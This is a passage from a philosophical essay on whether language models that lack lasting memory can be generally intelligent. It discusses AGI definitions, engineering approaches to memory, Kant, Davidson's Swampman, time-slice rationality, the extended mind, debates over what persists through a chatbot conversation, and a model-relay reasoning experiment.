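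The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the site, calls this an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. He objects that such an inference has to use everything we know, including how the system came about. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text.

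Maudlin's point applies to memory. If a stranger proves a difficult theorem, we can safely assume that she'll remember doing so tomorrow, because in people the two abilities nearly always go together. They don't in a language model, so the same proof is evidence of a wider set of abilities in her case than in the model's. This doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence, since the proof may be equally good evidence of reasoning in both cases.

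The objections Daily Nous lists from the article include that models have no agency and no sense of self, but not that they have no lasting memory. The closest objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. They judge intelligence by the ability a system ends up with, whereas Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. Another commenter, the philosopher Elisa Freschi, sides with Chollet and thinks the gap in data is so large that children and models must be learning in different ways.

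A chess master who lost the ability to learn would still be a master, but would slowly fall behind as other players found new openings. The loss makes no immediate difference if general intelligence is an ability that a system has at a given time, but it matters more every year if general intelligence includes keeping up with a changing world.

Daniel Story, also in the comments, argues that the article's definition shifts. Chen and his colleagues begin with nearly everything a human mind can do, but when critics bring up the body, they dismiss the tasks that involve it as an anthropocentric requirement. Chen and his colleagues could reply that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, but they can't say the same of memory. Recalling what a colleague said last week is plainly cognitive, and people do such things all day. Under this definition, a model without notes can count as generally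 intelligent only if such tasks fall within the exceptions that "almost all" allows, which depends on how one counts tasks. Memory storage is only a tenth of the Hendrycks battery, but most jobs depend on it within a few days.

In their reply, Marcus and his co-authors Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some early accounts also emphasized open-ended learning. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell whether a photograph has people in it, even when the pictures are new to them, but nobody takes this as proof of abstract thought.

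However, they say current systems lack persistent goals, reliable reasoning over long tasks, and independence from the people who set the tasks and correct the results. Memory isn't on their list, although Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which calls storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A goal can't persist without some record of it, but one line in a file would be enough. Working for months without correction is harder, because the system would have to learn from its own mistakes.

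Some of the disagreement comes from using one term for several things. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and considers the question itself a bigger problem than the article's argument. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, another post on LessWrong, suggests using several terms. "Weak AGI" would reason as well as a person but might lack long-term memory or the ability to learn as it goes. "Strong AGI" would do everything an average person can do on a computer.

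A system that performs perfectly within each session and keeps nothing afterwards would be a weak AGI but not a strong one. It would score 90 out of 100 on the Hendrycks scale and about 38 on Fourati's. LeCun would say it lacks an essential characteristic of intelligence, and Chollet would ask how much experience it needed. No experiment would settle which of them is right, because they could all agree on everything the system can and can't do.

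### Long contexts, saved notes and new weights

There is still the factual question of how far engineers can make up for fixed weights. The simplest method is to leave everything in the context. A model can learn facts from what it reads there, and it can also get better at a task within a single long session. For example, if the context contains 20 corrected transcripts, the model's next transcript will probably be closer to what the user wants.

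Over months this takes a lot of memory. Suppose an assistant reads and writes 20,000 tokens each working day, or five million in a year. Llama-3.1-70B needs about 330 kilobytes of cache for each token, so a year's work for one user would need about 1.6 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single chip. Newer designs store less per token, but *A Definition of AGI* also warns that so much text can overload a model's attention. Some measurements support this. In *LongMemEval* (2024), Di Wu and colleagues asked chat assistants and long-context models 500 questions about information from earlier conversations, and found that accuracy dropped by about 30 percent over a long history.

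Saved notes take much less computation, because the software retrieves only the few that seem relevant. They work well for the kinds of facts the storage test covers, such as names, preferences and phone numbers. They also help with skills that someone can state as a rule. A written instruction to always use the Oxford comma works as well as practice. But an editor who has worked with the same author for years makes hundreds of small choices that neither could write down, and the software can retrieve only what a person or program has put into words. It also has to recognize which notes matter, so a note about a past mistake is useless if nothing in the new task resembles its wording.

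Changing the weights is closest to what happens when a person learns. *A Definition of AGI* suggests an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software keeps adjusting while the main network stays fixed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised a similar idea in August 2025, saying that "you could, even during the context, update the model's weights" (quoted in Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

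In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters a passage to read, had it write out what followed from the passage, and trained it briefly on what it had written. They then asked it questions about the passage without showing it again. Before this training, the model got about 33 percent right, and training on the passage alone hardly helped. After the researchers rewarded the model for writing more useful training material, it got 47 percent. A person taking the same test would call this remembering what they had read, although 47 percent would be a rather poor result.

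The method suffered from an old problem called catastrophic forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, because each round of training altered weights that the earlier knowledge depended on. People forget too, but reading something today doesn't usually make them forget what they read last week. The experiment also tested only facts. The nearest example for skills is XTX, a system that fine-tunes a small model on its own high-scoring runs. It can do this only because a game supplies a score, and transcripts and meetings don't come with one.

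These results come from small models and date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what the leading laboratories could do by late 2026. But Ding and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers still usually built agents to reset after each task.

Khoja and Hiscott examined seven abilities on which the two models had lost many points and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably fix all of them except storage. They expected storage to require a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, nonetheless gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A system with no storage can't score more than 90, so these estimates depend largely on how likely Khoja thought it was that someone would solve continual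 learning by then.

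## Whether a thought needs a past

In the forecast, Khoja treats lasting memory as something engineers could add to a system that already reasons. Some philosophers have argued that thinking depends on memory, or at least on having a past. If thinking required lasting memory, a system without it would have no thoughts, however well it did on tests.

### Counting the strokes of a clock

The best-known argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, first published in 1781. Kant wanted to explain how separate impressions form the experience of one object. The senses supply the impressions, but he held that their combination "can never come to us through the senses". The mind has to put them together, and it often receives them one after another.

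If you drew a line in your imagination but lost each part as you went on to the next, the line would seem to be only a point, as Scott puts it in *The Synthesis of Production and Reproduction*. Similarly, someone who counted the strokes of a clock but forgot the earlier strokes each time would never get past one. To think of a line or a total is to think of its parts together, so the earlier parts must still be available when the last one arrives.

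Kant uses the word "reproduction" for bringing back the earlier parts, and thinks we do it even with objects in front of us. According to Matherne (2015), Kant holds that perceiving an object involves forming an image that shows it from different sides. Someone walking round a house sees only part of it at a time, but still takes the back door to belong to the building whose front they saw a minute ago. Kant adds that we must recognize what we bring back as the same thing we were thinking of before. In *Arguing for Apperception*, Kitcher says that Kant's argument that the parts must all belong to one consciousness first appears in this step.

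The argument requires memory only for as long as the thought lasts. The person counting the strokes doesn't have to remember the clock the next morning, and patients with amnesia who do mental arithmetic meet the requirement even if they soon forget having done it. The counter doesn't have to remember each stroke separately either, since a running count is enough. Some thoughts take much longer. A mathematician who spends a year on a proof still needs access to the first steps at the end, though most mathematicians would write them down.

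One of Kant's examples, which explains how people form expectations about familiar objects, does involve older memories. Someone who sees the red of cinnabar thinks of the mineral's heaviness because they have found the two together before. But they could have learned this association decades ago and retained nothing new since.

Kant also changed his mind about reproduction, as *Matter in Mind* points out. He first describes it as a priori, roughly meaning that any experience depends on it, but later withdraws this because reproduction "rests on empirical conditions". If reproduction is just how human minds happen to work, other minds might not need it. For example, a mind that took in a whole line at a glance would have no earlier parts to bring back.

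### Swampman

Donald Davidson's argument implies that thought depends on the thinker's past, whether or not the thinker remembers it. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, goes home, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says Swampman doesn't recognize anyone, because it has never met anyone, and that its words mean nothing. He can't see how it could have any thoughts.

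His reasoning comes down to this:

1. What someone's words and thoughts are about depends on their past contact with things in the world, or on words that other contact of this kind has given a meaning.
2. Swampman has had no contact with anything.
3. So its words and thoughts aren't about anything, which means that it has no thoughts.

Davidson supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes contain a different liquid that looks just like water. A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet both say "Here's a glass of water". Each learned the word "water" from the liquid around her, so they mean different things by it, even if nothing in their heads is different. Davidson thinks everyday cases also show that what people mean depends on their surroundings. If someone accepts a sentence whenever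 they see the moon and at no other time, it probably means something like "There's the moon". Without such links between sentences and things in the world, he argues, we could never find out what other people mean.

But Putnam's example shows only that people with different pasts can mean different things, not that someone with no past means nothing. On its first evening, Swampman would say "There's the moon" when it saw the moon, just as Davidson would have. In an earlier essay, Davidson describes two people with no common language who learn to communicate, and says that the speaker's past social situation is irrelevant. A stranger who met Swampman in the swamp could apparently learn to understand it in the same way.

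Davidson could reply that by the time the stranger had finished, Swampman would have a past. He says in a footnote that an object created by accident or by design could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right history. That makes his claim much less dramatic. Swampman would start thinking at some point in its first days or weeks, although nobody, including Swampman, would notice any change.

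Other philosophers reject the first premise. John Searle holds that meanings are in the head, so an exact copy of Davidson's head would contain them too. Jerry Fodor accepts that one can sort beliefs by their links to the outside world, but thinks psychology should study only a person's inner states, all of which Swampman shares with Davidson.

In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan takes seriously the possibility that the dispute is only about words. When a man thinks of his wife, he normally has a brain that evolved for thinking, a history of dealing with her, a certain arrangement of neurons, and dispositions to respond specifically to her. These nearly always go together, so people have never had to decide which of them the word "thought" requires. Swampman has the arrangement of neurons and, it seems, the dispositions, but he has no evolutionary history and no past dealings with the wife.

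Millikan nonetheless thinks there is a real question, because a science needs to group things that are alike for a reason. Humans are alike because they inherit copies of the same genes and natural selection removes most harmful changes. That is why a psychologist can study a few people and learn about the rest. No such process connects Swampman with humans. She also argues that an organ has a purpose only because of what it did for earlier members of the species. Swampman's brain therefore has no purpose, so it can't work correctly or incorrectly, and she concludes that it doesn't think.

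This would be a good reason to leave Swampman out of a study of human evolution. It is a weaker reason to deny that Swampman thinks, since what we know about people would still let us predict what it does. Ordinary medicine would work on it, for example. Millikan accepts that if humans salivate, then Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. She objects only that the step from Davidson to Swampman rests on logic and not on a causal connection.

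Swampman can solve every problem that Davidson could, whether or not it has thoughts. If it wrote out a valid proof, a mathematician could check the proof and use it, even if the symbols had meant nothing to Swampman. It would be exactly as intelligent as Davidson on Legg and Hutter's definition. Someone who thinks intelligence requires meaningful thoughts could still agree with Davidson that Swampman has no such thoughts at first. But they would then have to say that it becomes intelligent later without getting any better at solving problems.

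The example also shows that having a past is different from having a memory. A patient with severe amnesia can recall little of their past, while Swampman has what look like memories of a whole lifetime he never lived. A better memory wouldn't give Swampman a past, so even if Davidson is completely right, his argument doesn't show that thinking requires persistent memory.

A language model's training gives it a history, so it isn't a Swampman. Davidson allows that people can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he thinks all thought and language must rest on some direct contact with things. A critic could therefore object that a model trained only on text has the wrong kind of past. This objection is about how the model learned its words, so it would still apply if the model remembered every conversation.

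### Rational at every moment

Brian Hedden takes nearly the opposite view of the past's role in rationality. His *Time-Slice Rationality* defines a time-slice as a person at a single moment. For the purposes of rationality, your slices yesterday and today are related much as two different people are. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's critical review of Hedden's book on the subject, sets out its two principles. Synchronicity is the claim that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time. Impartiality is the claim that your beliefs about what you think at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about what other people think. Sarah Moss (2015) defends a similar view, that what you can rationally believe or do now depends only on your present mental state, so whether someone is rational overall depends only on whether they are rational at each moment.

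Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys you and makes two perfect copies. If rationality required people to keep their beliefs in line with their earlier ones, we would have to know whether either copy is you before we could say what it should believe. On Hedden's view, we only need to look at the copy's present state of mind.

His view conflicts with a standard rule called conditionalization. If you learn some evidence E and nothing else, your new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal your old confidence in H on the assumption that E is true:

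new P(H) = old P(H | E).

Under this rule, once you are certain of something you have to stay certain, because further evidence can't lower a probability of 1. But people forget. Say you look at the departures board at noon and become certain that your train leaves from platform 3. By evening you have forgotten the platform and know only that the station has four. The rule implies that you should still be certain of platform 3. Hedden's principles imply that you should be 25 percent confident in each platform if you have no reason to favour one. Hedden's answer seems right, since a poor memory isn't a failure of reasoning.

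Hedden also rejects a related principle, Reflection, which requires your present confidence to match the confidence you expect to have later. Under Reflection, if you knew at noon that you would forget the platform, you would have to be only 25 percent confident of it even while looking at the board.

Frank Arntzenius (2003) described a case in which someone's confidence should apparently fall although he forgets nothing. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If he goes by sea, he will lose his memory of the journey on arrival and have a false memory of the mountains instead. He knows all this. In fact the coin lands heads, and while he is looking at the mountains he is certain of it. Once he arrives, however, he knows that he would remember mountains either way. If he relies only on what he can tell at that moment, his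 confidence should be

P(heads | remembers mountains) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½.

His memory is accurate, but he can no longer tell that it is. A theory based only on his present state of mind gives this result easily, while conditionalization does not.

Plans are harder for Hedden to account for. Suppose you decide in January to spend a week in Lisbon in June. Every day you still intend to go, believe there is plenty of time to book, and don't book. Your attitudes are consistent each day, but one morning the flights are full. Justin Snedegar argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that a theory of rationality needs at least one requirement that applies over time, namely that people fill in the details of their partial plans.

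A defender of time-slices could say that on some day it was foolish to wait longer. But each day's delay may have added so little risk that no single decision to wait was a clear mistake. The defender could also appeal to Impartiality and compare your slices to flatmates who each leave the washing-up to the next person. The result is bad, although nobody has been irrational. This comparison is less convincing for plans, because people make plans so that their later selves can treat a question as settled. If your slice in March owes no more to your slice in January than to a stranger, it is hard to explain why a decision made in January should settle anything.

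Abelard Podgorski (2016) objected that we judge whether people reason well, and that reasoning is spread over many moments. Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there may be requirements on how people reason, as long as these follow from more basic requirements on what they should think at each moment.

If Hedden is right, an agent with no persistent memory can be perfectly rational. If his critics are right, it may fail to meet some requirements on plans, but only for plans that take longer to carry out than its memory or notes can cover. Memory matters in either case, because what you remember now is part of your present mental state and is often your best evidence. Without that evidence, you can have perfectly rational beliefs and still fail at what you are trying to do, as the traveller who has forgotten the platform may miss the train.

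### Otto's notebook

If a traveller writes down a platform number, the note might be part of their memory or only a substitute for it. Clark and Chalmers (1998) address this question in *The Extended Mind*, whose most famous example compares two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the role for him that Inga's memory plays for her.

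They name four features that make this a clear case of belief:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it contains something relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are sure the first three matter but less sure of the fourth, because a person might acquire a belief without ever consciously accepting it.

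One objection is that Otto can't use his notebook in the shower. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep, yet nobody says her beliefs disappear overnight. Another objection is that Otto's link to his notebook is slow and narrow compared with the links inside a brain. They answer with the example of Lucy, whose brain retrieves memories through an unusually poor connection. They argue that she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, as long as she can recall the address without a struggle.

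Clark and Chalmers put the mind partly outside the head in a different way from Putnam or Davidson. Putnam's two women behave identically because the difference between them lies in the past. A double of Otto whose notebook gave the address as 51st Street would walk to 51st Street. The notebook affects what Otto does now, and Clark and Chalmers ask in a footnote whether the mind is "in the present". Their fourth condition, however, involves the past, and they suggest either dropping it or relying mainly on features of the present.

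Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, reply that the notebook is a tool. They agree that being inside the skull isn't what makes something part of the mind, but think notebooks don't qualify for two other reasons. First, written words have meaning only by convention, whereas Inga's memory doesn't get its meaning that way. Second, Otto has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, and Inga does none of this. Human memory also has its own regularities, such as people's tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best, and it is unlikely that any similar law covers notebooks, address books and strings tied round fingers.

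They also argue that working closely with the notebook doesn't make it part of Otto's thinking. The heart pumps blood to the kidneys, which filter it, but that doesn't mean the heart filters blood. In a later paper, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that something is part of a process because it is connected to that process.

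The argument about meaning depends on a theory of how thoughts get their meaning, and Richard Menary objects in *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) that Adams and Aizawa don't have one. Some of the accounts they mention make meaning depend on history. On Millikan's, for example, nothing in Swampman's brain would have more meaning of its own than the ink in Otto's notebook.

Their argument about processes is better, but how much it proves depends on what we want to explain. We can predict which street Otto will walk to if we know what is written in his notebook and that he trusts it, but to predict his mistakes we have to know how he stores the information. Inga might confuse the museum with another one she visited that week, while Otto might misread his own handwriting. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that such considerations don't rule out extended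 minds unless we add further claims that he finds implausible.

During a conversation, a chatbot's transcript meets the first condition better than Otto's notebook does, because the software supplies it for every token. It is also easily available, although models use very long texts less reliably. Models usually accept what the transcript says, but they sometimes notice a mistake in it and correct themselves. The transcript may not meet the fourth condition, because the software can insert words the model never produced, even into the model's own replies. Clark and Chalmers similarly ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer the question.

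A stored transcript fails the first condition if the software never uses it after the conversation ends. If the software searches old transcripts and adds relevant passages to new conversations, whether they meet the condition depends on how regularly and how well it does so. Clark and Chalmers expect no sharp boundary between such cases.

Adams and Aizawa's contrast between remembering and reading is hard to draw within a single conversation. A model uses its own earlier words and the user's in the same way, through attention, so it has no separate kind of recall like Inga's. The contrast can be drawn between the weights and the transcript, since a model can name the capital of France when nothing in the context mentions it. Even a transcript that met all four conditions would give the system beliefs only for as long as the transcript lasts, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that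 a transcript makes the system one continuing person.

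## When a different agent produces each word

Birch's *AI Consciousness* (2025) compares chatbots to doctors in Britain. Patients used to see the same family doctor each time they were ill. Now they often see a different one, who knows them only from their notes. Suppose a doctor promises that patients will again have the same doctor at every appointment, because each successor will get a full transcript of all the earlier conversations. Few patients would accept this. The transcript may help the next doctor give good advice, but that doctor is still a different person.

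The case becomes more extreme if the doctor changes at every word. Each new doctor reads the conversation so far, adds one word to the reply and leaves. The patient sees only a screen, where the words "The rash suggests an allergy, so stop taking the tablets" gradually appear. The patient would naturally assume that one person wrote this advice, although ten people did.

Birch thinks chatbots create a similar illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, set out his argument before rejecting it. It comes down to this:

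1. Each step in a conversation with a chatbot is a separate event, and successive steps may run on different networks in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas.
2. Only the text of the conversation continues from one step to the next.
3. On any reasonable theory of personal identity, a text isn't enough to make the participants at different steps one individual.
4. So no conversation partner is present throughout, and the user's impression of one is an illusion.

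The third premise concerns psychological continuity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit defined as overlapping chains of links between mental states. Remembering an experience is one such link, and carrying out an earlier intention is another. Someone who has forgotten a childhood fear of heights may still avoid ledges because of it, which also links the adult to the child. Birch considers the reply that each step could rebuild the beliefs and desires that a person with the same conversation history would have. He answers that the rebuilt states would probably differ considerably from the earlier ones, because the network's state at one step leaves much of its next state undetermined.

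One can also picture a chatbot as an agency of identical writers. A customer sends in a line of dialogue, whichever writer is free adds the reply, and the next line may go to another writer. Each writer works on many scripts at once, perhaps adding ten words to other scripts for every word added to this customer's. The customer never notices when the writer changes, because all the writers work in exactly the same way.

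In both pictures, nobody stays for the whole conversation. But the doctors differ in training, memories and habits, while the writers differ only in when they work. Which picture is more accurate depends on how companies run their models.

### Experts, machines and models

Birch's first premise relies partly on mixture-of-experts models, a design that many leading systems use. He incorrectly describes them as having "many separately trained sub-networks" and a mechanism that sends the user's query to the most relevant one. That would resemble a clinic where the receptionist sends a patient with a rash to a skin specialist.

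Each layer of a transformer normally has one small network after its attention step. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers have several versions of this network, called experts. A router, which is another set of weights, chooses a few of them for each token. If *x* is the vector at one position, the experts' contribution is

output = the sum over the chosen experts i of gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x),

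where Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert *i* and gᵢ(x) is how much weight the router gives it. This saves computation, because the model can have far more weights than it uses for any one token. Developers train the experts, the router and the attention layers together as one network. An expert can't answer a query by itself, or even produce a word, because its output is only an ingredient for the layers above.

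The router chooses experts again at each of these layers for every token. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 8 experts each, and the router picks two experts per layer. That gives 28 possible pairs at each layer and 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, possible routes through the network. If each route counted as a different doctor, the doctor would change at nearly every token, even if the whole conversation ran on one machine.

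Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why this way of counting is wrong. All tokens go through the same attention layers, and every expert reads from and adds to the same running vector. The model can therefore use its results from earlier tokens, whichever experts helped to produce them. A better comparison is one doctor who uses different parts of the brain to remember a drug's name and to notice that a patient is worried. Keeling and Street also deny that a change of route has to break psychological continuity, but their reason is that they don't think a chatbot's character is inside the model at all.

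Moving a conversation to another server matters more, but it still differs from changing doctors. A doctor who reads a colleague's notes doesn't learn the suspicions that the colleague never wrote down. On the new server, a copy of the same model processes the transcript and rebuilds the key-value cache, including any plan for a rhyme that the first copy had formed. According to Beckmann and Butlin, companies usually rebuild the cache because storing and moving it would be expensive. The software normally keeps the cache within a single reply, so these moves tend to happen between replies, not between words.

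Birch is right that one state of the network doesn't determine the next, since the software draws each token at random. But once it has drawn the token, the text and the weights determine the next state. Someone who rolls a die to choose a restaurant doesn't become a different person when it lands, although nothing in their mind beforehand determined where they would eat.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that when a conversation moves between servers, we could say either that a new individual comes into existence and repeats its predecessor's history, or that one individual continues and the software periodically rebuilds its internal states. They find the second description plausible because the rebuilt states are almost identical to the old ones. If they are right, a user could talk to the same individual throughout a conversation even though the servers keep changing.

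The doctor comparison works much better when a service changes models, for example by sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length. The new model can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. It has to read the transcript and form its own interpretation. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, one model writes "His hunger", planning to end the line with "rabbit", but another takes over and finishes it with "grew into a lifelong habit". The second model has the full transcript but not the first model's plan. Birch's second premise is therefore close to the truth when the model changes. When only the machine changes, the premise leaves out the weights, which are the same on both machines and carry most of what the new machine would need.

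### What might last through a conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users do have a conversation partner, a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory. An instance is a model running on some hardware, and its successor is an instance that receives its conversation history, including the latest exchange, as context. A thread is a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. In Birch's example, the instances in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas belong to a single thread.

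Beckmann and Butlin summarize Chalmers's case that the conversation partner is a thread. He wants the partner to be whatever processes the messages and produces the replies. It should also last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it seems to have, and form a unified system. The model doesn't qualify, because it is an abstract function that might never run. It also stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas the partner may learn the user's name halfway through. And a model can behave like a physicist in one conversation and a pirate in another, so no one set of beliefs fits it.

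The hardware isn't the conversation partner either, because one conversation may use many machines, which may each be processing other conversations at the same time. The partner could instead be a virtual instance, which is one model running one conversation on whatever machines are available. Chalmers rejects this because the service can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end the partner. Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances because they think such a switch replaces the old internal states so thoroughly that the conversation probably has two minds in succession, if it has any.

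Chalmers compares his view to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. One body then has two streams of memory, much as one model can take part in two conversations. But he claims only that the conversation partner has quasi-beliefs, meaning that one can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment also has quasi-beliefs, so a thread needn't be very intelligent to have them.

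The definition of a thread sets no minimum duration for each instance. Suppose the software alternates between two models, with one producing the odd-numbered tokens and the other the even-numbered ones. Each model receives the text so far, so a single thread runs through both. The text would probably remain coherent, because each model would produce a token that fitted what was already there. But it is hard to see what this thread contains besides the text. One could conclude that each token comes from a brief interaction between a text and a set of weights, and that coherent writing doesn't require an agent that lasts any longer.

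Alternating models would still have more continuity than alternating doctors. Each model has to process every token, including those the other wrote, to build its own cache. If the software keeps both caches, each model follows the whole text and writes half of it. Two novelists might write a story in the same way, taking turns to add a word. Their plans could conflict if one was working towards "rabbit" and the other towards "habit", and a word that helped one plan might spoil the other. Chalmers would count one partner here and Beckmann and Butlin would count two, but both counts are compatible with the same story.

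Keeling and Street look for the user's partner in the conversation itself. They think a chatbot's character is what Daniel Dennett called a real pattern. A pattern is real in this sense if it lets us describe something more efficiently than by listing every detail. The standard example is the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. A small arrangement of cells called a glider seems to travel diagonally, and anyone who spots it can predict what will happen without working out every cell. Similarly, suppose a user tells a chatbot off for being condescending, and it apologizes profusely when it later makes the same mistake. We can predict this far more easily by saying that the character remembers the telling-off than by tracing billions of computations.

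Keeling and Street also use this idea to answer the objection that users only project a mind onto the chatbot. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, Wilson, but imagining Wilson's thoughts doesn't help him predict where the ball will roll. But if two people guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request, its reply shows both of them who was right.

If the pattern is in the conversation, it can continue no matter which models produce the words. Keeling and Street compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. The character would end only if a new model couldn't continue it faithfully, or if a user's message suddenly replaced it with a different character. They allow that some conversations may contain no such character, since the instruction "You are a pirate" may produce nothing but pirate clichés. They also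 assume, without trying to prove it, Dennett's view that being predictable in this way is enough for having mental states.

Even on that view, a role needn't have a mind. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta playing a Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The other player can predict the Queen's next move from the Queen's wish to keep order at court, or equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. Roberta's wish and beliefs also explain what happens when she stops playing, so there is no need to suppose that the Queen has a mind as well. Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because the model has no coherent psychology of its own that could explain the character.

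A language model's abilities limit those of the character it plays. An actor can play a queen who is worse at chess than she is, but not one who consistently plays better. A model can play a character who can't do long division, but without other tools, the character can't solve a problem that the model can't. If a service switches to a weaker model, the character might keep the same manner and memories of the conversation but suddenly become worse at mathematics.

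### Persistence and intelligence

Even if Birch is right that no conversation partner lasts from one step to the next, the advice about the rash may still be correct, and producing it may still have taken intelligence. His manifesto is about consciousness, and he allows that a single forward pass might have mental states of its own. Anyone who uses his example of the doctors to argue that language models aren't intelligent must also assume that intelligent work has to come from one lasting individual.

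Whether one individual persists, whether the words show intelligence, and whose intelligence they show are separate questions. A doctor who gets steadily drunk during a consultation is the same person at the end but gives worse advice. After the switch to a weaker model, the character has the same manner but less ability.

A familiar style doesn't prove who produced the words either. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares recognizing a chatbot's style to hearing an unfamiliar guitar solo and thinking it sounds like David Gilmour. The listener may be right about the style even if an imitator is playing. Loi thinks the same character could appear in different systems, and that one system could persist while its character changed. He adds that nobody has yet shown in controlled tests that people can reliably recognize Claude's character once its name and pet phrases are removed.

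Loi also reports six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI "self": the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a model together with the system around it. The choice of boundary could affect which of these gets credit for the answers on a mathematics test, but it wouldn't change the answers.

A chess program could run on a different computer for every move, receiving the game so far each time. If the program has no random element, it would play exactly the same moves as on one computer. Anyone who thinks the play on one computer shows intelligence has to say the same about the play on many. It is natural to attribute that intelligence to the program, which every computer has in full. Keeling and Street make a related point about the doctors. If the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, she would presumably continue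 the first doctor's mental life. Unlike two real doctors, two running copies of one model are functional duplicates.

In the version with a new doctor for every word, the doctors are all competent but have different memories and opinions. When the screen shows "The rash suggests an", the next doctor has to choose between "allergy" and "infection", which requires most of the reasoning behind a diagnosis. The doctor who adds "the" before "tablets" has an easier job, but still has to understand the sentence. The reply takes more thinking than usual because several people, instead of one, have to work out what is wrong with the patient. The case shows that an intelligent reply doesn't have to come from one person, but it doesn't show that a process without intelligence could produce one.

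However, a plan might be lost when the next stranger takes over. The doctor who wrote "suggests" may have been thinking of an infection and intended to recommend an antibiotic. A later doctor who disagrees with a word can't erase it, though someone can still correct the reply by adding "or possibly". Little is likely to go wrong over a single sentence, but in a long investigation each newcomer needs to know why the others did what they did, as the programmers in the relay experiment discovered.

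*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) describes a system designed for this problem. Each run of the model that doesn't reach an answer leaves a plain-text handoff with three parts: a summary of what it found and what is currently believed, a compact working state, and one concrete next step, with a reason why that step could change or confirm the answer. The handoff can also include rough working, but the next run has to check anything important in it before relying on it. These notes record the purpose of the work, which might never appear in a text that strangers write one word at a time.

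Suppose a specialist writes "The rash suggests an allergy, so stop taking the" and a first-year student adds "tablets". The sentence shows a good deal of intelligence, but hardly any of it is the student's. If the student had instead chosen the word after "suggests an", the quality of the advice would depend mostly on the student. One way to test whose intelligence matters is to replace one of the writers with someone less able and see whether the result gets worse. Two recent experiments did something like this with language models.

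### Models that finish one another's reasoning

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model begin a solution and a less accurate one finish it. They used 5,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school and college-level questions. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B each wrote full solutions. The researchers measured the model's total uncertainty in each solution by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it had given to its own tokens, then cut the solution after roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent of that total. Gemma-3-1B or Llama-3.1-8B then received the problem and the unfinished solution.

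The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. Working alone, Gemma-3-4B got 68.1 percent and Llama-3.1-70B got 60.8 percent.

| Starts the solution | Finishes it | Finisher alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
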